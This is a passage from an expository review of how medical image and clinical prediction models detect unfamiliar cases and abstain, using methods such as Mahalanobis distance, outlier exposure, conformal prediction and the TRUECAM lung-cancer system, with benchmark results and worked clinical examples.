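Here f(x) is the list of features for image x, μ is the class average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The formula measures distance relative to how much the features usually vary. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has a standard deviation of 10. A case that differs from the average by 5 units has a distance of 5 if the difference is in the first feature, but 0.5 if it is in the second. The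 model abstains when even the nearest class is too far away.

Rashid and colleagues note that such methods prevent arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, but that they assume roughly Gaussian features and need a separate threshold for each dataset.

The Gaussian assumption can hurt performance on medical data. Roy and colleagues' skin model had 512 features, so a mean and a full covariance matrix contain 512 + 512 × 512 = 262,656 numbers. The researchers had 8,854 training cases of common diseases, unevenly divided among 26 classes. Mahalanobis distance separated common diseases from rare ones with an AUROC of 68.1%, compared with 72.1% for plain softmax confidence. The researchers believe that some classes had too few cases for a reliable fit, and that the method does well on public benchmarks because their classes are balanced.

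More data would not solve the problem of features that place an unfamiliar image among familiar ones, as happened with the dogs and cats. Researchers call this feature collapse. The method that Zhang and colleagues preferred, a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, is meant to prevent it. During training, the method limits how much each layer can stretch its input. If a layer's largest stretching factor λ exceeds a cap c, the method multiplies the layer's weights by c/λ. The aim is to keep distances between features roughly in line with distances between images:

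L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

where h(x) is the list of features, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit is the important one here, because it stops a strange image from landing on top of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues treat the cap as equivalent to both limits, but on its own it guarantees only the upper one. A layer that shrank every image to the same point would also satisfy it.

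The method also replaces the final layer with a Gaussian process, which measures the similarity of two cases as exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between their features. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A case far from all the training cases is similar to none of them, so the Gaussian process gives its logits a large variance. The network then averages the softmax over the plausible values of the logits. If the logit for melanoma is 3 higher than the logit for nevus, the probability of melanoma is 0.95 when that difference is certain, but only about 0.71 when the difference has a standard deviation of 5.

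This method takes a single run of the model and lowers confidence as an image's distance from the training images grows. But the distance between two images doesn't reliably indicate whether they show the same disease. A keratosis may look more like the melanomas in the training set than a poorly lit photo of a new melanoma does.

Prototype methods also compare each case with reference examples, but few researchers use them to recognise unfamiliar inputs. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 medical imaging studies that used prototypes, but only three were mainly about open-set recognition, the task of separating known classes from unknown ones.

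### Training the network to be unsure

Developers can also train the network to have low confidence on some unfamiliar inputs. In outlier exposure, they add training images from outside the known classes and penalise the network unless it spreads its probability for these images evenly across the known classes.

Hein and colleagues used smoothed random noise for this purpose, so they did not need to collect outliers. Half of the images in each training batch were noise. Their stronger method, adversarial confidence training, also searched near each noise image for the version on which the network was most confident, then trained the network to be less confident on that version. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

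| Images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Adversarial noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers photographed from the street | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| Random noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

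Adversarial training worked almost perfectly on noise and very well on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on familiar photographs. It didn't help with CIFAR-100, whose images are small photographs of objects much like those in CIFAR-10. The network had learned to give low confidence to images that resembled noise, which photographs of other objects don't. A skin model trained this way might reject a corrupted file, but there is little reason to expect it to reject a keratosis.

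The results also depend on the training data. A network trained on house numbers did become less confident about CIFAR-10 photographs, with its confidence falling from 0.732 to 0.435. The architecture stayed the same, so the theorem about high confidence far from the data still applied. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence still reached 99.9% on random noise, although the noise had to be 45.3 times as bright, instead of 8.1 times.

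### Adding a class for "none of these"

An extra class gives the softmax somewhere to put its probability when no listed diagnosis fits. An ordinary extra class doesn't solve the problem far from the data, because another class's logit may grow faster. Rashid and colleagues therefore changed how the network calculates the extra logit:

z_none = w · f(x)² + b

The network squares each feature, and every weight in w must be positive. Suppose a network has a single feature of size s, with a melanoma logit of 3s and an extra logit of 0.1s² − 5. At s = 5 the logits are 15 and −2.5, so the network predicts melanoma. At s = 40 they are 120 and 155, so it predicts the extra class. Rashid and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, under a weak condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class eventually has the largest logit as inputs move farther out in almost any direction.

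This fixes a flaw that neither temperature scaling nor a confidence threshold could. It offers no guarantee for a keratosis, whose features are probably about as large as a melanoma's. For inputs this similar to the training data, the model still has to learn the extra class from examples, and Rashid and colleagues use a separate set of outliers to train it.

### Rare skin diseases as training examples

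Some patients have diseases too rare for a model to learn individually, and their cases can serve as realistic outliers. Roy and colleagues at Google used such cases to train a skin model. Their dataset held 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs that medical assistants had taken with ordinary digital cameras. Dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The researchers classed the 26 diseases with at least 100 cases each as common and the other 199 as rare.

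The researchers used 68 of the rare diseases for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for testing, with no disease in more than one group. Without this separation, a network could do well in the test by memorising the rare diseases. In a clinic, too, a network may receive photographs of diseases it was not trained on.

Their network had 94 classes, one for each common disease and one for each rare disease in the training set. They trained it with a hierarchical outlier loss:

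L = L_fine + λ L_coarse

L_fine is the usual training loss for the correct disease. L_coarse is the same loss applied to the total probability of the correct group, common or rare. The constant λ sets the weight of L_coarse.

Suppose a training patient has a rare disease, and the network gives that disease a probability of 0.1, the other rare diseases a total of 0.4 and the common ones a total of 0.5. L_fine is 2.30 and L_coarse is 0.69. Moving 0.2 from the common diseases to the other rare ones leaves L_fine unchanged but lowers L_coarse to 0.36. The network therefore lowers its loss by placing the patient in the rare group, even when it picks the wrong rare disease.

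In use, the model scores how unfamiliar an input is by adding up the probabilities it assigns to all 68 rare classes. For a disease outside the training set, it might assign only 0.01 to each of 60 rare classes, but these add up to 0.6, enough for it to abstain at a threshold of 0.5.

The table gives the main results for networks pretrained on a very large collection of everyday photographs. AUROC measures how well each method separated the 65 unseen rare diseases from the common ones. Accuracy is the share of patients with common diseases who got the right diagnosis. All rows except the last are averages over five training runs.

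| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| One extra class for all rare diseases | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| 68 extra classes, λ = 0 | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 0.1 | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Hierarchical loss, λ = 1 | 71.3% | 50.5% |
| Ensemble of five varied networks with hierarchical loss | 83.0% | 76.3% |

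Much of the improvement came from giving each rare disease its own class. The coarse part of the loss raised the AUROC by 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between runs, and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. When it was given a weight of 1, both fell sharply. In networks pretrained in three other ways, the hierarchical loss improved detection of rare diseases compared with a single extra class, but lowered accuracy on common diseases by 2.3 to 5.3 points.

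Performance also improved as training included more rare diseases. With 17 of them, the AUROC was 73.1%, hardly better than with none, but it rose to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with 68. The number of cases grew too, from 230 to 1,111, so the improvement could be due to more diseases, more patients or both. Performance had not levelled off, so collecting more rare cases would probably help.

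An AUROC of 83% still means that in about one in six pairs, the patient with the common disease looks more unfamiliar than the one with the rare disease. The ensemble's FPR@95 was 61.4%, which is poor under either definition of that measure. Its AUROC was higher, at 89.2%, for diseases that can kill or permanently impair a patient if left untreated, but that group had only 64 test cases.

#### The clinical cost matrix

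Roy and colleagues also scored the model by the consequences of its decisions. A dermatologist checked the costs, which they describe as rough approximations.

| Patient's disease | Model gives the right diagnosis | Model gives a wrong diagnosis | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rare | Not possible | 1 | 0 |

At every threshold compared, the varied ensemble had a lower total cost than one built from five standard pretrained networks with a single extra class. Its cost was lowest when it caught 92% of the rare cases.

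That figure should not guide a clinic's choice of threshold, because rare diseases made up 44% of the test cases, a far higher share than a clinic would see. They made up only about a fifth of the original collection. At 44%, a model with 76.3% accuracy on common diseases would have an average cost of 0.57 if it answered every case and about half that, 0.28, if it abstained on every case. At 20%, the two costs would be nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.40, so a model with a good threshold would abstain less often.

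The matrix also leaves out the expense and delay of referring a patient with a rare disease. It gives every wrong diagnosis the same penalty, so calling a melanoma harmless counts the same as confusing two kinds of rash. The comparison between the two ensembles is still useful because it used the same penalties and patients for both.

### Conformal prediction

The methods described so far produce a score, but someone still has to choose the threshold. Conformal prediction outputs a set of diagnoses instead of a single one. It uses data to choose the threshold so that, for familiar cases, the set contains the true diagnosis at a rate fixed in advance.

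The developer first sets aside calibration cases that played no part in training. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to its true diagnosis. A melanoma that the model called "melanoma, 0.9" scores 0.1, and one that it called "nevus, 0.9" scores 0.9. For n calibration cases and an error level α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and an error level of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest score sets the threshold. Suppose that score is 0.80. For a new patient, the output then includes every label with a score of at most 0.80, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.20.

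| Melanoma probability | Nevus probability | Labels in the set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Melanoma | Answer |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | Melanoma, nevus | Abstain |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | Nevus | Answer |

If only two diagnoses are possible, a set that contains both rules out neither, so it amounts to abstention. A set of two could still be useful if there were ten possible diagnoses, because it would rule out the other eight.

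The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. Ignoring ties, it therefore has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score. The argument doesn't require the model to be well calibrated or even good, but a poor model produces more sets with two labels.

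The guarantee applies to the error rate across all patients, not the rate among those who get a single diagnosis. A set with both labels always contains the right one, so every error falls among the single answers. Suppose the error rate is 5% across 1,000 familiar patients, and 400 of them get both labels. All 50 errors are among the other 600, a rate of 8.3%. In Zhang and colleagues' lung cancer study, a version with a 1% error level was wrong in 1.9% of its single answers.

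An unfamiliar case can go undetected. If the model gives a seborrheic keratosis a melanoma probability of 0.98, "melanoma" has a score of 0.02 and enters the prediction set, while "nevus" has a score of 0.98 and stays out. The output is a single label, as it would be for an obvious melanoma. The counting argument doesn't apply to this patient because the calibration cases included no keratoses.

Conformal prediction can help when a model is less confident on unusual cases. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* reports a test on unusual kinds of prostate tissue. Without conformal prediction, the system made 44 errors in detecting cancer (25%). With it, the system made three (2%) but flagged 143 cases (80%) as unreliable. Errors fell mainly because the system declined to answer, which is reasonable for tissue it handles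 badly but leaves most cases to the pathologist.

### TRUECAM, a complete system

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues described TRUECAM in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The system combines several of these methods and is designed for lung cancer slides. Its underlying model distinguishes adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, two kinds of lung cancer.

A digital slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the software cuts it into tiles, often thousands. The network classifies each tile and averages the results for the patient. Its distance-aware spectral-normalised Gaussian process layers are meant to keep dissimilar tiles apart in the feature space. On the main collection of slides, these layers alone raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.5%.

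The next step removes ambiguous tiles. Pathologists had labelled whole slides but not individual tiles, so normal tissue on an adenocarcinoma slide also carried the label "adenocarcinoma". Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles by their features into three groups. One group came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, another mostly from squamous cell slides, and the third was mixed.

The mixed group contained two-thirds of all training tiles. The researchers discarded it and trained a new network on the rest. For a new patient, the system also ignores tiles that fall into the mixed group. Discarding the mixed group raised accuracy further, while removing the same number of tiles at random lowered it. A pathologist examined sample tiles from two slides and found that the ambiguous ones showed inflamed normal lung, connective tissue or dead tissue, which don't help to tell the two cancers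 apart.

Conformal prediction then gives each patient one label or both. In the preprint of *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 100 patients for calibration and 89 for testing, and averaged the results over many random divisions of the data. At a 5% error level, the system abstained on about 15 of the 89 patients, and the number it misclassified fell from 14 to fewer than 4. The published paper gives the same figures.

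Abstention accounts for only part of that improvement. With the new layers and the tile removal but no abstention, accuracy was about 90%, which would mean about nine errors. The conformal step therefore prevented roughly five more errors, but it referred 15 patients, about ten of whom the model would have diagnosed correctly.

A stricter error level leaves many more patients without a single answer. At 1%, the version without tile removal gave a correct single answer to seven more patients than the dropout version did, an increase of 23.4%. These figures imply a total of about 37 of the 89 patients, which would leave more than half of the 89 for a pathologist to diagnose.

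#### Slides that show neither cancer

The conformal step can't be relied on to catch a slide that shows neither cancer, so TRUECAM checks for unfamiliar slides first. The preprint tested this check on slides of cancers of the bladder, adrenal gland, uterus and eye. Most were bladder cancers, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because aggressive ones can look very much like lung cancer. The published paper instead used normal lung tissue from beside a tumour, which a laboratory could easily submit by mistake.

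| | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar slides | 698 slides of non-lung cancers, from 631 patients | 218 slides of normal lung tissue |
| AUROC | 0.949 | 0.960 |
| Unfamiliar cases caught at the chosen threshold | 99% | 98% |
| Familiar cases wrongly rejected at that threshold | 39% | 13.1% |
| Label coverage with no check, half the cases unfamiliar | 0.478 | 0.477 |

The last row shows why the check is necessary. Label coverage should have been 0.95, but half the cases had no correct label available, so coverage could hardly have been much above half that figure. In the published test, removing the slides the check flagged raised coverage to 0.931.

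The fall in wrongly rejected cases from 39% to 13.1% does not show that the system improved, because the unfamiliar slides were different and the thresholds caught slightly different shares of them. Both figures are high for a laboratory that seldom receives an unfamiliar slide. If 10 of 1,000 cases were unfamiliar, wrongly rejecting 13.1% of the rest would mean about 130 unnecessary referrals to catch nearly all of the 10.

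Despite the complex design, the score behind these results is just 1 minus the average of the tiles' highest softmax probabilities, which come from the output layer. In the published test, it did better than the uncertainty from the Gaussian process, which had an AUROC of 0.910. The distance-aware layers and tile removal still seem to have helped indirectly, since the same kind of score had an AUROC of only 0.876 on the ordinary network in the preprint.

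The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues built TRUECAM on two pathology foundation models, UNI and CONCH. Gaussian process uncertainty was then the better score, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993 on the normal tissue. As the preprint suggests, this is likely because distance is more informative when the features are richer.

TRUECAM also uses conformal risk control to guard against unfamiliar slides that the check misses. This lowers the probability a label needs to enter the set, so more patients get both labels and the system abstains more often. With this adjustment, label coverage stayed close to 0.95 as the share of unfamiliar slides rose. But the calibration data must include unfamiliar slides, and a hospital can only guess what its own unfamiliar slides will look like. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a detection threshold chosen in testing may not work as well on unexpected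 slides.

Bradley Malin, one of the senior researchers, told Vanderbilt Health that TRUECAM offers "a thoroughgoing, versatile and efficient solution" to overconfidence on unfamiliar cases. The evidence that it is versatile is fairly good, since wrapping foundation models in TRUECAM improved results in 65 of 80 comparisons on other cancers. "Thoroughgoing" is an overstatement, because TRUECAM has been tested on only two kinds of unfamiliar slide and has not been tested with working pathologists.

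Xiaoge Zhang told PolyU (2026), the Hong Kong university where much of the work took place, that the system could help handle clear-cut cases while pathologists review the uncertain ones. In the test on 89 patients, the system gave a single label to about 74, the clear-cut cases, and nearly four of those labels were wrong. If pathologists stopped checking such cases, about one in 20 of those patients would get the wrong diagnosis, with nothing to prompt a second look.

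## How well abstention works in tests on medical data

The developers of an abstention method usually design its first test themselves, so comparisons that test many methods the same way are more informative. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. The scores included dropout sampling, deep ensembles and several based on distances between features. None consistently beat plain softmax confidence at separating a model's correct answers from its mistakes.

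Some of these scores had improved calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs in earlier work. But error detection depends only on how a score ranks the cases, so better calibration may not help. In a simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, two models gave identical answers and ranked them in the same order by confidence. One was well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.02, while the other was never less than 90% confident and had a calibration error of 0.45. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors.

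The six datasets mostly tested ordinary mistakes on familiar images. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, added many kinds of distribution shift, mainly using everyday photographs, and again found that softmax confidence was the best score overall. They argue that the usual tests had hidden this by rewarding detectors for spotting unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong answers. Suppose a model that distinguishes apes from bears correctly labels an ape of a species it was not trained on. In the usual tests, a detector of unfamiliar inputs gets credit for rejecting this correct answer and for accepting a familiar bear that the model has labelled "ape". The objection matters less for a disease missing from the model's list, since rejecting the case is then always right.

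### Measuring errors and warnings together

Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among answered cases, averaged over every level of coverage. Suppose a model answers five cases and, from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If it answers only the first case, its error rate is 0. Adding the others one at a time gives error rates of 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the average of all five rates is 20%. The AURC would be 13% if both errors had come last and 71% if they had come first.

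Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, used this measure to compare nine scores on four medical tasks. They distorted images with blur, noise and changes in brightness, and held out images from particular hospitals, laboratory batches or disease variants. The table gives the AURC of softmax confidence in percent, where lower is better and a dash marks a test they did not run.

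| Task | No shift | Distorted images | New hospital or batch | Unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 0.544 | 0.913 | 0.799 | 49.3 |
| Cells under a microscope | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | – |
| Lung nodules on CT, benign or malignant | 6.69 | 8.18 | – | 12.1 |

The skin model looked very safe until researchers tested it on new kinds of lesion. These were benign keratosis-like growths and actinic keratoses, and the researchers counted the actinic keratoses as malignant. Every lesion was still either benign or malignant, so the correct answer was always available to the model, but its AURC rose about ninetyfold. A model that guessed at random with meaningless confidence would have an AURC of about 50%. A test that only changed the hospital would have missed almost all of this failure.

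The skin model's AURC of 49.3% could reflect poor accuracy, a poor confidence score, or both. A classifier that is wrong about half the time and ranks its answers at random would have an AURC of about 49%, as would one that is wrong 81% of the time but ranks its answers perfectly. The second would still be usable for its most confident 19% of cases. Other confidence scores did not solve the skin model's problem, though, with AURCs between 45.5% and 51.1% on the unseen variants.

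Bungert and colleagues also built a tool for looking at the images behind such failures. Many of the benign growths unseen in training had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data. If the network has learned that these features mean cancer, a confidence score has little chance of detecting the failure.

Dropout sampling did best overall, but its advantage was small. On chest X-rays without shift it lowered the AURC from 15.3% to 14.9%, and on skin images it made no difference. Results also varied between kinds of unfamiliar images in ways the averages don't show. A method that trains a network to output its own confidence did best when the unfamiliar skin images came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center but fell behind when they came from a hospital in Barcelona. On chest X-rays, dropout sampling improved results for brightened images and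 worsened them for darkened ones. A hospital therefore can't simply choose the method with the best published average. Bungert and colleagues conclude that the systems they tested are not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Finding strange images and finding wrong answers

A score that detects unfamiliar images well may be poor at detecting wrong answers. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations. They tested 16 detection methods on images that contained rulers or annotations. The table shows AUROCs in percent for one of their two network designs.

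| Score | Finds rulers in skin photographs | Finds wrong skin diagnoses | Finds annotations in ultrasound | Finds wrong ultrasound diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.3 | 64.0 | 55.8 | 66.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 49.9 | 64.2 | 56.0 | 66.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9 | 62.1 | 77.1 | 52.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 80.7 | 61.7 | 77.4 | 53.9 |

Softmax confidence was no better than chance at picking out images with rulers. To see why, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited all 478 images, covering each ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same picture, and compared the model's answers before and after. In some cases, the ruler or annotation had raised the model's confidence, though it was unrelated to the disease. The researchers suggest the object may resemble a pattern the model had linked to a diagnosis in training.

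The distance methods had an advantage because the researchers took the features from an early layer, where previous work had shown that rulers are easiest to detect. A hospital would not know in advance which layer suits its next unfamiliar input. A ruler also differs from skin in simple ways, such as its straight lines, but a rare disease may not. In tests by Roy and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance was worse than softmax confidence at detecting rare skin diseases. Both results make sense if distance mainly detects images that look different from the training images.

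Anthony and Kamnitsas next discarded the predictions with the lowest scores. When the score was softmax confidence, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate, but the share of images with a ruler or annotation hardly changed. More of the correct diagnoses on those images also depended on the ruler or annotation, and became wrong once it was removed. When the score was Mahalanobis distance, fewer of these images remained, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than without abstention.

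They therefore recommend using both checks, which gave the most trustworthy predictions but also the most referrals. If each check accepted 75% of familiar cases and the two were independent, the model would answer only 56% of them.

#### Why heatmaps add so little

Using heatmaps as a further check alongside confidence added almost nothing to error detection in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, which covered 303,768 decisions by each model.

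The explanation is partly mathematical. In the convolutional network, the score for a finding equals the average of the values in its heatmap plus a constant, so the heatmap shows the location of the same evidence that produced the score. A confident false alarm comes from high values in the heatmap, and these are usually inside the chest, just as they are for a real finding. A heatmap therefore isn't the independent monitor that Leveson recommends.

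The researchers also refitted the error detector using labelled X-rays from each new site. Heatmaps still did not improve the detection of false alarms, but at Stanford they helped detect missed findings, raising the AUROC by 0.03 for one model and 0.05 for the other. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a hospital with labelled local cases should use them to reset the model's thresholds and confidence scores instead.

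### Abstention can fail without a change of hospital

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tests abstention on intensive care data. The models predict which of 25 conditions a patient has, including kidney failure and coronary artery disease. The main model, MedFuse, combines measurements from the patient's record with a chest X-ray. The training and test sets contained different patients from the same data collection, so the hospital and the list of conditions stayed the same.

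For each condition, a model abstained on the patients it was least certain about. The researchers then computed the AUROC among the remaining patients and averaged it over many thresholds. This selective AUROC should be higher than the ordinary AUROC if abstention removes the patients who are hardest to classify.

| Model | AUROC, all patients | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 |
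| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 |
| MedFuse (records and X-rays) | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 |
| MedFuse with reweighted training | 0.742 | 0.764 |

Abstention lowered the average AUROC of MedFuse, both simpler models, and two other models that combine records and X-rays in different ways. Results varied widely between conditions.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the problem to class-dependent miscalibration, in which a model's confidence is roughly right for patients without a condition but badly wrong for patients who have it. MedFuse's calibration error averaged 2.1 percentage points over all patients, but 8.9 points among patients without the condition and 49.2 among those with it. For a group of upper respiratory diseases, the overall error was 0.7 points, the lowest of all 25 conditions, but the error among patients who had one of these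 diseases was 92.1 points. An error that large means that, for nearly all of these patients, MedFuse predicted with more than 90% confidence that they had none of the diseases.

#### A calibrated model with the same problem

This can happen even when every probability is correct. Suppose a model gives 900 patients a 5% probability of having a disease and 100 patients a 40% probability, and 45 of the first group and 40 of the second have it. The model answers "no" for everyone because no probability reaches 50%. If it may abstain on 100 patients, it abstains on the second group, where its predictions are least certain. The 45 patients with the disease in the first group still get a "no" with 95% confidence.

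The AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.50 because the model gives all the remaining patients the same probability, so it can't distinguish the sick ones from the rest. But the error rate also falls, from 8.5% to 5%. A lower selective AUROC therefore doesn't prove that abstention made the remaining predictions less accurate.

This model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its calibration error among the 85 patients with the disease is about 79 points. Recalibration would not help, because fixing this would require better information about who is sick. The same problem may explain why temperature scaling did not help MedFuse.

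Reweighting makes mistakes on patients with rare conditions count more during training. It raised MedFuse's selective AUROC from 0.705 to 0.764, but it also raised the overall calibration error from 2.1 to 4.9 points. Across the three models that combine records and X-rays, Lechuga López and colleagues describe the gains as small, dependent on the condition and rarely statistically significant. Reweighting is worth trying, but a hospital should also count how many patients with each condition the model still confidently classifies as not having it.

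### Conformal guarantees at a new hospital

The guarantee behind conformal prediction holds only if new patients resemble the calibration patients. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) tests what happens when they don't. Its models use gene activity in the blood to predict which sepsis patients will die. The data covered 936 patients, 248 of whom died, from four studies. The researchers trained and calibrated each model on three of the studies and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each study had been the test set.

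The target for label coverage was 90%, but a logistic regression that used the activity of 7,660 individual genes reached only 56.4% on average. The same kind of model reached 91.0% when it used 50 scores, each summarising a group of genes that work together. Calibrating instead on labelled patients from the fourth study brought label coverage close to 90% for both models. The shift between studies had broken the guarantee, and a hospital would have needed its own labelled patients to discover this.

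The 50-score model met its target, but its AUROC was 0.563, barely better than guessing. With only two possible labels, a model can always reach its target by returning both often enough. For example, if 30% of its single-label answers were wrong, it would have to return both labels for 70% of patients to reach 91%. Shukla and colleagues also tried abstaining below a confidence threshold, which sometimes improved predictions for the remaining patients. One of the four studies had only 35 patients, so its results are very uncertain.

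A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for the patients who need it most. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, describe an extreme case in which a model has memorised 90% of a population and has no information about the rest. Its prediction sets can achieve 90% label coverage overall by containing the right label for everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

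A milder version of this appeared in tests on images of tissue that may contain a tumour. The model was trained on images from one hospital and tested on a mixture of 90% from that hospital and 10% from another. The calibration images came from the same mixture, so the guarantee applied, and overall label coverage reached 90%. But on the images where the model was unreliable, standard conformal sets contained the right label substantially less often.

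Zhou and colleagues train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. This improved label coverage on the unreliable images while keeping the sets small. A hospital needs labelled images from its current patients to train the second model, and the tests used between 200 and 2,000 images for training and calibration together. The method may work well for a new scanner, which soon produces hundreds of examples, but a disease that appears once a year would provide too few.

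#### Detecting a shift does not show how much harm it does

A test outside medicine suggests that monitoring patients for signs of change would be too imprecise a way for a hospital to decide when to stop relying on the guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic for eight prediction tasks, each with a target of 90%. Label coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another, although all eight went through the same disruption. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, but their results had almost no relation to how far label coverage fell.

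The largest drops tended to occur in models that depended heavily on a single input. Lee proposes checking for this dependence before deployment, but the check also raised a false alarm for the task that lost only 0.1 points. The check worked less well for neural networks than for the decision-tree models that Lee mainly studied, so there is little basis yet for using it on medical image models.

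### A sepsis model that abstains usefully

The most encouraging result comes from a very simple rule, which is to answer only when confidence is above 0.75. Campagner, Agnello and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Blood Count and Monocyte Distribution Width–Based Machine Learning Algorithms*, developed models that use this rule to detect sepsis from routine blood tests. They trained the models on emergency patients in Palermo and tested them on 3,535 patients in five other groups from Italian emergency departments and intensive care units. The share of patients with sepsis ranged from 6% to 34% across the groups.

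Every model made predictions for more than half of the patients in every group, and nearly always for more than 70%. For most of the models, abstention improved both sensitivity and the share of sepsis alerts that were correct. In a test on held-out patients from Palermo, the best model made predictions for 97% of cases, and the share of alerts that were correct rose from 60% to 72%. Sensitivity rose from 86% to 90%, but only about 21 of these patients had sepsis, so one patient could account for that change.

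The researchers also turned their results into a rule that a doctor can apply by hand. It uses the neutrophil count and the monocyte distribution width, which measures how much monocytes, a type of white blood cell, vary in size.

| Monocyte distribution width | Neutrophils (billion per litre) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 24.1 | Any | Sepsis |
| Above 20.5, up to 24.1 | Above 8.6 | Abstain |
| Above 20.5, up to 24.1 | 8.6 or below | No sepsis |
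| 20.5 or below | Any | No sepsis |

The rule classified 90% of the held-out patients from Palermo. Its results imply that it identified 17 of the 21 patients with sepsis, abstained on three and missed one.

This task suits abstention better than the diagnosis of unfamiliar skin lesions. Every patient either had sepsis or did not, so the correct answer was always one the models could give. The models used a short list of blood measurements, and much of the difference between hospitals was in how ill their patients were. An orthopaedic hospital in Milan lacked equipment to measure monocyte distribution width, so the researchers had to estimate it from the other tests. The share of correct alerts dropped considerably there.

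Campagner and colleagues used only past records, so no doctor received a referral from these models. Because sepsis needs quick treatment, a trial would have to measure how long referred patients waited as well as how accurate the models were on the cases they did answer.

### From a test result to a clinic

Even a detector that does fairly well in a test may catch few unfamiliar patients, because such patients are rare. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease that was missing from the training data, and a detector passes 95% of familiar cases and 70% of unfamiliar ones. The 70% figure is realistic, since the ImageNet detectors described earlier passed more than 60% of unfamiliar photographs at a similar setting.

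| | Familiar patients | Unfamiliar patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 49 | 6 | 55 |
| Answered by the model | 931 | 14 | 945 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 55 patients. Doctors who review them will find an unfamiliar disease in 6, or about one in nine. The model gives an answer for the other 14 patients with unfamiliar diseases, and all 14 answers are wrong.

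In a research test with 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images, the same detector would flag 25 familiar images and 150 unfamiliar ones. About 86% of its flags would be correct, compared with 11% in the clinic. Researchers who report the share of correct flags therefore need to test on a realistic mix of patients.

Most of the model's mistakes in this clinic would be on familiar patients. If it is wrong on 10% of them, it makes 98 errors on familiar patients and 20 on unfamiliar ones. A detector that responds only to novelty would flag about 5 of the 98 by chance and 6 of the 20, so it would catch about 11 of the 118 errors. A confidence threshold can catch many more of the errors on familiar patients, which is the main argument for combining the two checks, as Anthony and Kamnitsas do.

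Confidence thresholds work best when the model's output shows uncertainty, as it did for the liver tumours that nnU-Net failed to mark and the patients with borderline blood counts. A distance check can also flag images that look different from the training data, such as those with rulers. Neither method reliably catches a new disease that resembles a known one, or a patient whose illness leaves no sign the model has learned to recognise.

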